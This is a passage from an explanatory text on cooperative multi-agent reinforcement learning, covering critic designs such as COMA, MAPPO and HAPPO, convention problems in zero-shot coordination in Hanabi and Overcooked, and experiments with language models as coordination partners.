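where θᵢ stands for the actor's parameters, α is a small step size and πᵢ(x) is the probability that the actor gave to x. The gradient ∇ log πᵢ(x) is the direction that makes x more likely fastest, so a higher score pushes harder towards repeating x. This is the *policy gradient* update. Many methods in this family differ mainly in how they compute the score.

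### Credit for one agent's action

The simplest score is the team's reward, but in a large team it is a poor measure of how any one agent did. Suppose 100 agents each choose right or wrong by tossing a coin, and the team earns 1 for every right choice. One agent's choice changes the total by 1, while the other 99 choices give it a standard deviation of about 5.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA, which compares what happened with what the agent might have done instead. Its central critic estimates a value Q for every joint action. Agent i's score is

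Q(joint action) − Σ πᵢ(y) Q(same joint action, but with agent i playing y),

where the sum runs over all of agent i's actions y. With 100 agents, everyone else's contribution cancels, leaving a score of +0.5 for a right choice and −0.5 for a wrong one.

In the climbing game, suppose both agents choose at random and play (b, c), which gives the team a payoff of 6. Against c, agent 1's three actions average 3.67, so its score is 6 − 3.67 = 2.33. Against b, agent 2's three actions average −5.67, so its score is 6 − (−5.67) = 11.67. Agent 2 gets more credit for the same payoff because one of its alternatives would have given the team −30.

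Subtracting this baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. The baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes, and the agent's action probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on the update cancel out on average.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles in which each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The table gives average win rates. The column for separate critics shows the better of two versions. Under the hand-written rule, units approach and attack one enemy at a time.

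| Units on each side | Separate critics | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 47% | 63% |

COMA beat the separate critics every time, though on the last battle it still lost to the rule.

### MAPPO and its independent twin

Later results made the central critic look less important. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a widely used single-agent method that limits how far one update can change a policy. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) compared two multi-agent versions in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. MAPPO's critic receives global information, while IPPO's receives only what the agent observes. Both critics estimate how well the team will do from the current situation, whereas COMA's critic values each joint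 action separately.

On 22 of 23 StarCraft maps, the median win rates of IPPO and the better version of MAPPO were within four percentage points of each other. The exception was a battle of 27 units against 30, which MAPPO won 94% of the time and IPPO 70%. The number of agents also seemed to matter in the card game Hanabi. With two players, both methods averaged about 24 points out of 25, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8.

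MAPPO also beat QMIX in six football scenarios, scoring in at least 66% of attempts while QMIX scored in at most 16%. A central critic can't explain that result, because every football agent already observed the whole state.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) reports a much larger advantage for MAPPO in a task where three agents should spread out over three landmarks. MAPPO earned an average reward of 1.9, against −23.2 for IPPO, but these figures come from only three runs. The MAPPO agents also covered fewer landmarks on average (0.27, against 0.96 for IPPO), so the higher reward is hard to interpret as better coordination. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the same family of tasks, IPPO was at most slightly behind MAPPO.

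### Why a central critic leaves the trap in place

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proved that accurate central and separate critics give an actor the same update on average. A separate critic estimates the average value of an agent's action over everything its teammates might be seeing and doing. A central critic estimates a value for each of those cases, but the agent's updates average over them because the agent cannot choose which case it is in.

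The table works this out for agent 1 in the climbing game when both agents choose at random.

| Agent 1's action | Central critic's score if agent 2 plays a, b or c | Average of those scores | Separate critic's score | Average COMA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11, −30, 0 | −6.33 | −6.33 | −2.89 |
| b | −30, 7, 6 | −5.67 | −5.67 | −2.22 |
| c | 0, 0, 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5.11 |

The central critic correctly values (a, a) at 11, but that value enters agent 1's update only when agent 2 plays a. COMA's average score is 3.44 higher for every action, so the differences between actions are unchanged. In all three cases, agent 1 starts moving towards c. When Lyu and colleagues ran the game 50 times with each kind of critic, both ended at (c, c). A single controller that chose both actions found (a, a).

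The same thing happened in a task where two agents push a heavy box to one of two destinations. The farther one gives a reward of 100 and the nearer one 10, but neither agent can move the box alone. Both kinds of learner ended up with the reward of 10.

The central critic also makes individual updates noisier. It scores action a anywhere from −30 to 11, while the separate critic always scores it −6.33. This noise matters most when agents must coordinate precisely. In one test, two agents had to choose the same door, with a treasure behind one door and a tiger behind the other. They could listen for clues first, but opening different doors carried a penalty of 100. The learners with a central critic stopped listening and agreed on a door in advance, and they did worse than learners with separate critics.

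COMA's gains are compatible with the theorem, which assumes accurate critics. In practice, a separate critic has to keep relearning its averages as teammates change, while a central critic has a steadier target and may learn faster. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between biased values and noisy updates. Most of their larger tests showed little difference between the two types of critic.

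Giving a critic the hidden state can even do harm. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) show that if the critic doesn't also receive what the agents have observed, it can push policies in the wrong direction on average. In the tiger task, listening doesn't move the tiger, so such a critic gives the same value before and after the agents listen, even though they know more afterwards. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories. They also point out that COMA's proof of convergence to a local optimum holds only if the agents observe the full state.

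### Updating one agent at a time

A team can do worse when all its agents update at once, even if each update would be an improvement on its own. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each choose a number and their shared payoff is the product. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve, centred on −0.25 for agent 1 and 0.25 for agent 2, so the expected payoff is −0.0625. If the other agent did not change, agent 1 would do better with a higher number and agent 2 with a lower one. If each update can move a centre by up to 1 and both agents move that far, the centres become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected payoff falls to −0.5625.

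If they update in turn, agent 1 moves to 0.75 and the payoff rises to 0.1875. Agent 2 now does better with a higher number, so it moves to 1.25 and the payoff rises to 0.9375. Very small simultaneous steps would also have raised the payoff. The larger ones failed because each agent judged its step as if the other would not move.

Kuba and colleagues turned this idea into two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO. Both improve one agent's policy at a time, taking account of the changes already made in that round. HATRPO caps the size of each change directly, and HAPPO uses PPO's simpler approximation. The agents still act separately after training.

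The theory behind both algorithms splits the gain from a joint action into one term per agent. In the climbing game, random play averages −3.44, so (a, a) is worth 14.44 more. If agent 1 alone switches to a, the average falls by 2.89. If agent 2 then also switches to a, it rises by 17.33:

14.44 = −2.89 + 17.33.

The intermediate averages cancel in such a sum, so it is valid for any shared reward. Unlike VDN and QMIX, the method requires no assumptions about how the team's value depends on individual values.

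An agent that finds no improvement can leave its policy alone, which makes its term zero. If every agent's term is zero or more, the team's return cannot fall. (The proof also subtracts a penalty for the size of each change and assumes that the estimated gains are accurate, so practical versions only approximate the guarantee.) The return also has an upper limit, so it must converge. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises the method to a class of algorithms that update agents in this way, and proves that the return converges to that of a Nash equilibrium.

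The same rule stops the agents from reaching (a, a) from random play. Agent 1 would have to lower the payoff by 2.89 by switching to a before agent 2 could turn the loss into a gain, and the procedure rules out any change that lowers the payoff. If the agents start from random play and make full best responses in turn, agent 1 switches to c, agent 2 to c, agent 1 to b and agent 2 to b. The payoff rises each time, from −3.44 to 1.67, 5, 6 and 7, and then stays at 7.

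In Kuba and colleagues' experiments, HATRPO and HAPPO outperformed MAPPO and IPPO on every task tested, including StarCraft and simulated robots in which different agents controlled different joints. Some of the benefit of such methods may come from letting agents have different policies. In the paper's example game, half of the agents must choose 0 and the other half 1, and only two of the possible divisions earn a reward. Ten agents that share one policy and randomise separately succeed at most 2 times in 1,024, whereas ten agents with separate policies can succeed every time.

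Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, apply alternating updates to a coordinator and a large population of identical local agents. The coordinator can observe only k of them at a time. The procedure reaches a point where neither side can gain much by changing its policy alone. The possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as many observed agents. These limits on information rule out the plan of a controller who sees everything, but there is still a best plan for the information the agents have. Alternating best responses may miss that plan, but Anand and Karmarkar go too far in saying that agents with such limited information must settle for a Nash equilibrium.

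### Letting agents choose in sequence

A controller that assigns probabilities to joint actions has no bad local optimum in a one-shot game. A team can represent the same probabilities by choosing in sequence, with each agent learning the earlier agents' choices before it picks an action. Ten agents with ten actions each make ten choices among ten options this way, instead of one choice among ten billion. The *multi-agent transformer*, which Muning Wen and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this arrangement.

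In the climbing game, agent 2 can learn to answer a with a, b with b and c with c. Agent 1's actions are then worth 11, 7 and 5, so it chooses a. Together, the two agents act as a single decision maker that takes two steps.

Sequencing doesn't remove the need to explore. In the 2-1-0 game, suppose agent 2 has learned to play b whatever agent 1 does. Action a then looks bad to agent 1, and if agent 1 stops trying it, agent 2 gets no practice responding to it. Gradient learners can get stuck this way. If agent 1 still tries action a occasionally, agent 2 learns to match it, and a becomes the better choice.

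The drawback is that later agents must learn the earlier choices before every move, so the team needs a fast channel or a central computer whenever it acts. For comparison, Foerster and colleagues quote StarCraft results from a controller of this kind, which Nicolas Usunier and colleagues developed in 2016. It won 100% of the battles with five marines and 90% of those with dragoons and zealots, while the best COMA runs won 95% and 65%. But the controller also saw the whole map and could use more powerful commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing in sequence.

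### Copying a joint policy into separate agents

Designers who want agents to act separately can train the sequential team first and then train each agent to imitate its part. The second step is a form of *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce another's behaviour. A method proposed by Jianing Ye and colleagues in 2022 converts the team's task into a single-agent problem in which each step is one agent's choice, solves that problem, and distils the solution into separate policies.

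If all the agents observe the state, they can carry out a deterministic joint policy separately. In the climbing game, agent 2 doesn't need to be told that agent 1 chose a, because agent 1 always chooses a. A finite task in which every agent observes the state always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so separate agents can do as well as a single controller.

Copying a policy that randomizes is less safe. Suppose the two taxis have learned a joint policy that earns 2 by sending Auto home and Mobile to work half the time, and the reverse otherwise. Each taxi goes to each destination half the time, but separate copies that reproduce only those frequencies earn 1.5. To keep the 2, the designer has to pick one of the two assignments before making the copies.

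Partial observation causes a deeper problem. If the joint policy has agent 2 name the result of a coin toss that only agent 1 sees, agent 2 can imitate it only by guessing, and will be right half the time. The best plan for separate agents may differ greatly from the joint policy, for example by including a signal from agent 1, and imitation alone gives the agents no reason to find that plan.

### Optimism about teammates

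*Pareto actor-critic*, developed by Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht, keeps the actors separate but changes the score. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In a common-payoff game, this simply means the highest payoff. The method scores an agent's action as if its teammates would reply with whatever is best for the team:

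score of x₁ = the highest Q(x₁, x₂) over all x₂.

In the climbing game, agent 1's actions then score 11, 7 and 5, as in distributed Q-learning, and both agents move towards action a from the start.

Noise in the rewards causes errors in distributed Q-learning, but a central critic can distinguish the effects of chance from those of coordination. If (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, an accurate critic estimates its value as 7, so both agents still prefer a.

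The actors need no communication after training, but the method depends on teammates learning the replies it assumes. In the penalty game, a and c tie, so one agent may still settle on a and the other on c. Optimism can also mislead if the critic receives information that the teammates lack. Suppose agent 1 can take a safe payoff of 0.6 or let agent 2 guess a hidden coin toss for a payoff of 1. A critic that receives the coin's result scores the gamble at 1, because the best reply is a correct guess, but agent 2 can't see the coin, so the gamble is worth only 0.5. Finding the best reply can also take a lot of computation, since nine teammates with ten actions each have a billion possible joint replies.

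### Using the best joint action in a chase

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, separated the effect of learning joint values from the effect of acting on them. Two predators chased two prey on a grid, and each team learned with a table of values rather than a neural network. The study varied the animals' speed and stamina. One predator could capture prey alone, so teamwork could help but was never required.

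Independent Q-learners kept values for their own five actions. Central Q-learners kept values for all 25 joint actions of their team, but each rated its own actions by averaging over its partner's five, as if the partner chose at random. The central learners did worse in both roles on both grids. Central predators took up to 18 steps longer to make two captures.

In a third version, the predators used the same kind of table but both acted on the best joint action. When the prey were faster and stamina was unlimited, this cut the average capture time on the 5 × 5 grid from 40.8 steps to 23.7, a 42% reduction, with an improvement in all ten runs. The improvement resembles the difference between averaging and taking the best joint action in the climbing game. However, the predators still caught prey together no more often than predators acting at random.

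Elsewhere on the small grid, acting on the best joint action helped little or not at all, and in one setting it made captures take 5.7 steps longer. On the large 8 × 8 grid, it made captures take 6% to 15% longer in every setting, probably because the predators had too little experience. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best. On the large grid, the predators had never tried the joint action they rated best in 80% to 94% of the cases where it came up, compared with 14% to 27% on the small grid.

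Because of that same gap in experience, a programming detail changed the result of a comparison between independent and central learners. The usual code for independent learners breaks ties by taking the first action in the list, which was to move right, while the code for central learners breaks ties at random. With equal speeds and unlimited stamina on the large grid, chases between two independent teams were 5.5 steps shorter than those between two central teams. When both methods broke ties at random, the independent teams' chases were 5.6 steps longer. This change reversed the order in four of the six settings.

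Exact ties are rare in neural networks, so this error may not carry over to larger systems. The experience problem probably will, because the number of joint actions grows quickly. To act on the best joint action, the predators must also see the same state and use the same table, or a single controller must move both.

### Training language models as a team

Kumar and colleagues compared how well existing language models work together, but developers can also train the models jointly for a shared reward. In 2025, Shuo Liu and colleagues described a method for this in *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on writing and coding. The models make several attempts at the same task together, and the training program scores each attempt as a whole. Each model then becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above the average for the set,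 and less likely to repeat what it did in the others.

This replaces a learned critic with a comparison between attempts, but like the methods above, it pushes each model towards actions that do well on average. The models share a reward but still choose their actions separately. If two models were trained this way on the climbing game, starting from random choices, both would at first move towards c.

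Dividing the work so that agents choose in sequence can help a team reach the best outcome. Suppose one model writes a helper function and another reads it before writing the main program. The second model can learn to make good use of an unusual helper function, which makes it worthwhile for the first to write one. If both write at the same time, each has to choose without seeing the other's code, and an approach that works only when both adopt it is harder to learn.

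### Disagreement between teammates as a warning

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, November 2026) looks for failures in trained teams by finding starting positions where teammates' estimates of return differ. Agents with a shared reward should have roughly the same estimate, so the method takes each agent's highest Q-value and adds up the differences between every pair. It runs a test only if the total is in about the top 10% of those seen in a short calibration.

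The table gives failure rates for a task in which one agent knows the target landmark and sends messages to another, which has to move there. A test counts as a failure if the team's reward falls within the lowest 5% of rewards in ordinary play. The agents share one network in the first column of results and have separate networks in the second.

| How the researchers chose tests | Shared network | Separate networks |
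|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| At random, keeping only disagreements | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Genetic search for low rewards | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Genetic search, keeping only disagreements | 18.2% | 22.7% |

The filter increases the number of failures found per episode but discards many failures. With the shared network, the filtered search found 619 failures in 3,395 episodes, while the unfiltered search found 2,012 in 25,000. The method is therefore most useful when running an episode takes substantial resources.

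Filtering random tests lowered the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4% when three agents with a shared network had to cover three landmarks, but it made no significant difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies. In that game, 63% of failures with separate networks and 85% with a shared one involved no large disagreement at any point in the episode.

A low reward is weak evidence of poor coordination, since one agent may have acted badly or started in a difficult position. Disagreement between agents does not always indicate a fault either, because agents with different observations can reasonably expect different returns. Teammates can also agree perfectly while stuck at a bad equilibrium. In the 2-1-0 game, two agents who have learned to play b both correctly expect a return of 1.

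## Hanabi and partners who trained apart

Teammates can reach their team's optimum in training and still do badly with someone new. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the lever game. Two partners each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. If the partners pull the same lever, both receive its value. Otherwise they get nothing.

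Two agents who train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time, which is their *self-play* score. *Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs. Nothing in the game favours one of the nine levers over another, so these agents match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both pulled the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9.

The trained pairs did nothing wrong by the standard they trained for. A team that can agree beforehand on "the third lever" should pull it for the optimal payoff of 1, but a team with no shared names for the levers needs a rule that treats the nine equal levers alike. The best such rule is to pull the odd one, for a payoff of 0.9. Garrido-Merchán makes the more general point that treating a common-payoff game as a single planner's problem preserves the highest payoff but loses the information about which of several optimal joint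 actions each agent will choose.

No agent can solve this problem alone. If its partner always pulls one of the nine better levers, the odd lever earns nothing. An agent should pull the odd lever only if its partner will pull it more than about 11% of the time. The students who avoided the €9 circle had the same problem. Hu and colleagues therefore looked for a learning rule that separate designers could all adopt. They call this problem *zero-shot coordination*.

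### Private codes in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and five ranks, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order from 1 to 5. Each card in a stack scores a point, so the maximum is 25, though some shuffles make it unreachable. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint from a limited supply. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game.

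Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings. One of Hu and colleagues' agents hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another training run read the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. The base method was the best learning method for Hanabi at the time. Some agents also learned to predict which of their cards they could safely play or discard.

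| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they give no warning of how badly some of the agents will do with new partners.

### How other-play works

*Other-play* changes the training so that arbitrary codes earn nothing:

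1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours.
2. At the start of each training game, each agent receives its own random relabelling. A card that looks blue to one agent may look red to the other.
3. The agents play, and the program translates their actions back into the real game.
4. The agents learn from the shared score as usual.

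Training maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ, where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies. A code that depends on a particular colour now fails in training, because the partner sees a different colour.

In the lever game, an agent that always pulls "lever 3" finds that its partner's "lever 3" could be any of the nine, so it earns 0.11. Relabelling never moves the odd lever, because its value sets it apart. If the agents pull it with probabilities u and w, their expected payoff is

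0.9uw + (1 − u)(1 − w)/9.

This lever game has the same structure as the 2-1-0 game, including a trap where both agents avoid the odd lever. Hu and colleagues' agents instead pulled the odd lever, both in training and with new partners.

The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The sample was small, but the difference was large. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they lost all their lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

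### Conventions that survive relabelling

Other-play alone still left a gap of more than eight points in Hanabi. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours cannot remove such a code, because it is the same for every colour.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that the problem can persist even when training is complete. In their example, two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 for a match, lose 1 for a mismatch, and see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they must then choose whether to repeat or switch, like Bhaskar's taxis. Either convention is optimal under other-play and earns 0.5 on average when both agents follow it, but agents with different conventions average −0.5.

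As a remedy, Treutlein and colleagues train several other-play policies, score each with a tie-breaking function and keep the highest-scoring one. The function is a neural network with fixed random weights. Its input is a record of play that replaces the original labels with their order of first appearance, so the score doesn't depend on how the levers were labeled. The researchers proved that this method is optimal for designers who share an algorithm but not labels, and it came close to the optimum in two small games.

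They nevertheless found the solution unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary scoring network have already agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They would prefer to let designers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, though they concede that the boundary is vague.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much the code matters by varying the network design and other programming details of other-play in the cooperative card game Yokai. They kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. But one team wrote all the versions, so they may differ less than versions from separate companies.

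Other-play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns a wider class of symmetries from play and reports much better cross-play than the usual ones give.

### Training with more randomness

Off-belief learning addresses private codes more directly. Each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only what it literally reveals. Further rounds of training can then add conventions in a controlled order. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports smaller gaps between self-play and cross-play than for other-play, which scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. But *Expected Return Symmetries* points out that the method fails completely in the lever game, where there are no past actions to interpret.

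Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the gap in Hanabi with a simpler remedy. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, they trained agents using IPPO with an unusually large bonus for random play. After training, each agent always takes the action to which its policy assigns the highest probability.

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
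|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A large enough bonus provably leads learners from every starting point to the same joint policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate set of adjustable probabilities for every possible history, but the Hanabi results suggest that the effect also occurs in neural networks.

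The method can also rule out good plans. Suppose Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Agents who train together can use the light as a code and earn 10, but if half of all pairs use "on" for cat and half use it for dog, strangers average 0. Showing the animal earns 7 with any sensible partner, and a large bonus leads the agents to that plan. If showing the animal loses 8 points instead of 3, it still earns 2. But under a bonus large enough to remove the light codes, Bob guesses too randomly for Alice to risk giving up 8 points, so she learns to end the game. In Yokai, the gap closes only when the bonus is so large that the agents hardly learn to play.

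### Language models as new partners

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal costs 5. The best plan for strangers is to show it and earn 5, but many models used the light instead. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat, which worked with a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant a dog.

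If Alice thinks Bob will read the light correctly with probability c, using it earns 20c − 10 on average, which is more than the 5 from showing him the animal only if c is above 75%. A model that signals to a stranger may therefore be choosing its best action given an overconfident belief that the stranger will understand. More capable models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe plan of showing the animal, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75% of the time without this information and about 5% of the time with it.

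When Hayler and colleagues added to the prompt a principle that warned against arbitrary conventions and role assignments, the models consistently chose the safe plan. The principle reduced failures in five of nine small games for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok 4.1 Fast. It also made agents too cautious in games where partners could have established a convention during play.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer models that could test and revise their work. Each model had two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners, but could test it only in self-play. Each run had a fresh workspace and a differently worded prompt.

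One of their tests was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues introduced it in *OvercookedV2* (2025) after finding that agents in the original Overcooked failed with new partners mostly because they met situations they had never seen in training. In the new version, partners know different things, and some kitchens require them to establish a convention as they play. In one of these kitchens, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 in cross-play. Other-play agents scored 121 and −3. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172.

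In some cases, programs still scored lower in cross-play than in self-play. In a larger kitchen of the same kind, for example, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play. The models' training data may also have given them shared habits or knowledge of the game, but memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods, and the models also did well in two new kitchens.

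The results depended on the objective as well as the models' ability. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with their own partners but had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores.

### Faulty reasoning or a missing convention?

High cross-play scores between runs of one method do not guarantee success with people, who may follow conventions that the method never produces. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built bots to stand in for human Hanabi players. The bots first learned to imitate play in 101,096 two-player games from a website whose players share a set of written conventions, then improved through practice while staying close to the human style. They averaged 22.76 points with each other. With the bots as partners, off-belief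 learning scored 21.04, other-play 13.91 and an ordinary self-play agent 10.16. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose each move itself, scored 5.43, or 9.91 when its prompt described the conventions.

In a more direct test, Chirra and colleagues had models write Hanabi programs with and without the first level of the website's conventions, then paired the programs with a bot that follows those conventions. They also tested the programs with Dizdarević and colleagues' bots.

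| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, large randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no conventions | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with conventions | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
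| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The IPPO agents play almost perfectly with one another but score only 4.41 with the convention bot, so lack of skill cannot explain the low score. With the written conventions, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs got worse at playing with themselves but gained 11 points with the bot, which shows that they had lacked knowledge of the partner's convention. The same document barely improved play with the bots trained on human games, perhaps because people also use conventions beyond the first level.

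Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks in self-play while rewarding them for matching the moves of a program that followed the conventions. The best of these networks scored 24.14 in cross-play, 21.75 with the bots trained on human games, and 21.97 with the convention bot. An agent can therefore learn human conventions without lowering its self-play score much.

Testing with bots is still only a substitute for testing with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played the original Overcooked with AI partners, and scores were generally lower than when AI agents played each other. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings predict results with people,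 and describes a planned study with 100 participants to test this.

Some failures between language models have causes other than a missing convention. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that models that did well alone did worse when working with a copy of themselves, even though the copies could talk to each other. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave one model both partners' private information in the same partial form, to measure how much of the loss came from combining the information. Combining it accounted for only 14% to 20% of the total loss, and working as a pair accounted for the rest. Changing the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the models could do better without becoming better reasoners.

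The convention bot never changes its strategy, so its partner only has to know the convention. Two agents who are both choosing a strategy need to know more, because each has to predict what the other expects it to do, and so on without end, as in Hi-Lo. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods such as other-play assume common knowledge of the game.

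A small error can break that assumption. Suppose one agent's simulator wrongly records the odd lever as worth 1. That agent sees ten identical levers and picks one at random, while its partner pulls the odd lever. Although each agent reasons soundly from the information it has, they match only a tenth of the time, and their expected payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.09.

Anwar and colleagues solve this problem by treating the true game as a hidden state and each agent's version of it as a private observation. The agents train on many games, seeing each one with errors, and learn to coordinate well with new partners even when their versions differ. They no longer need common knowledge of the exact game, but they still need common knowledge of the range of possible games and how each agent's version might be wrong.
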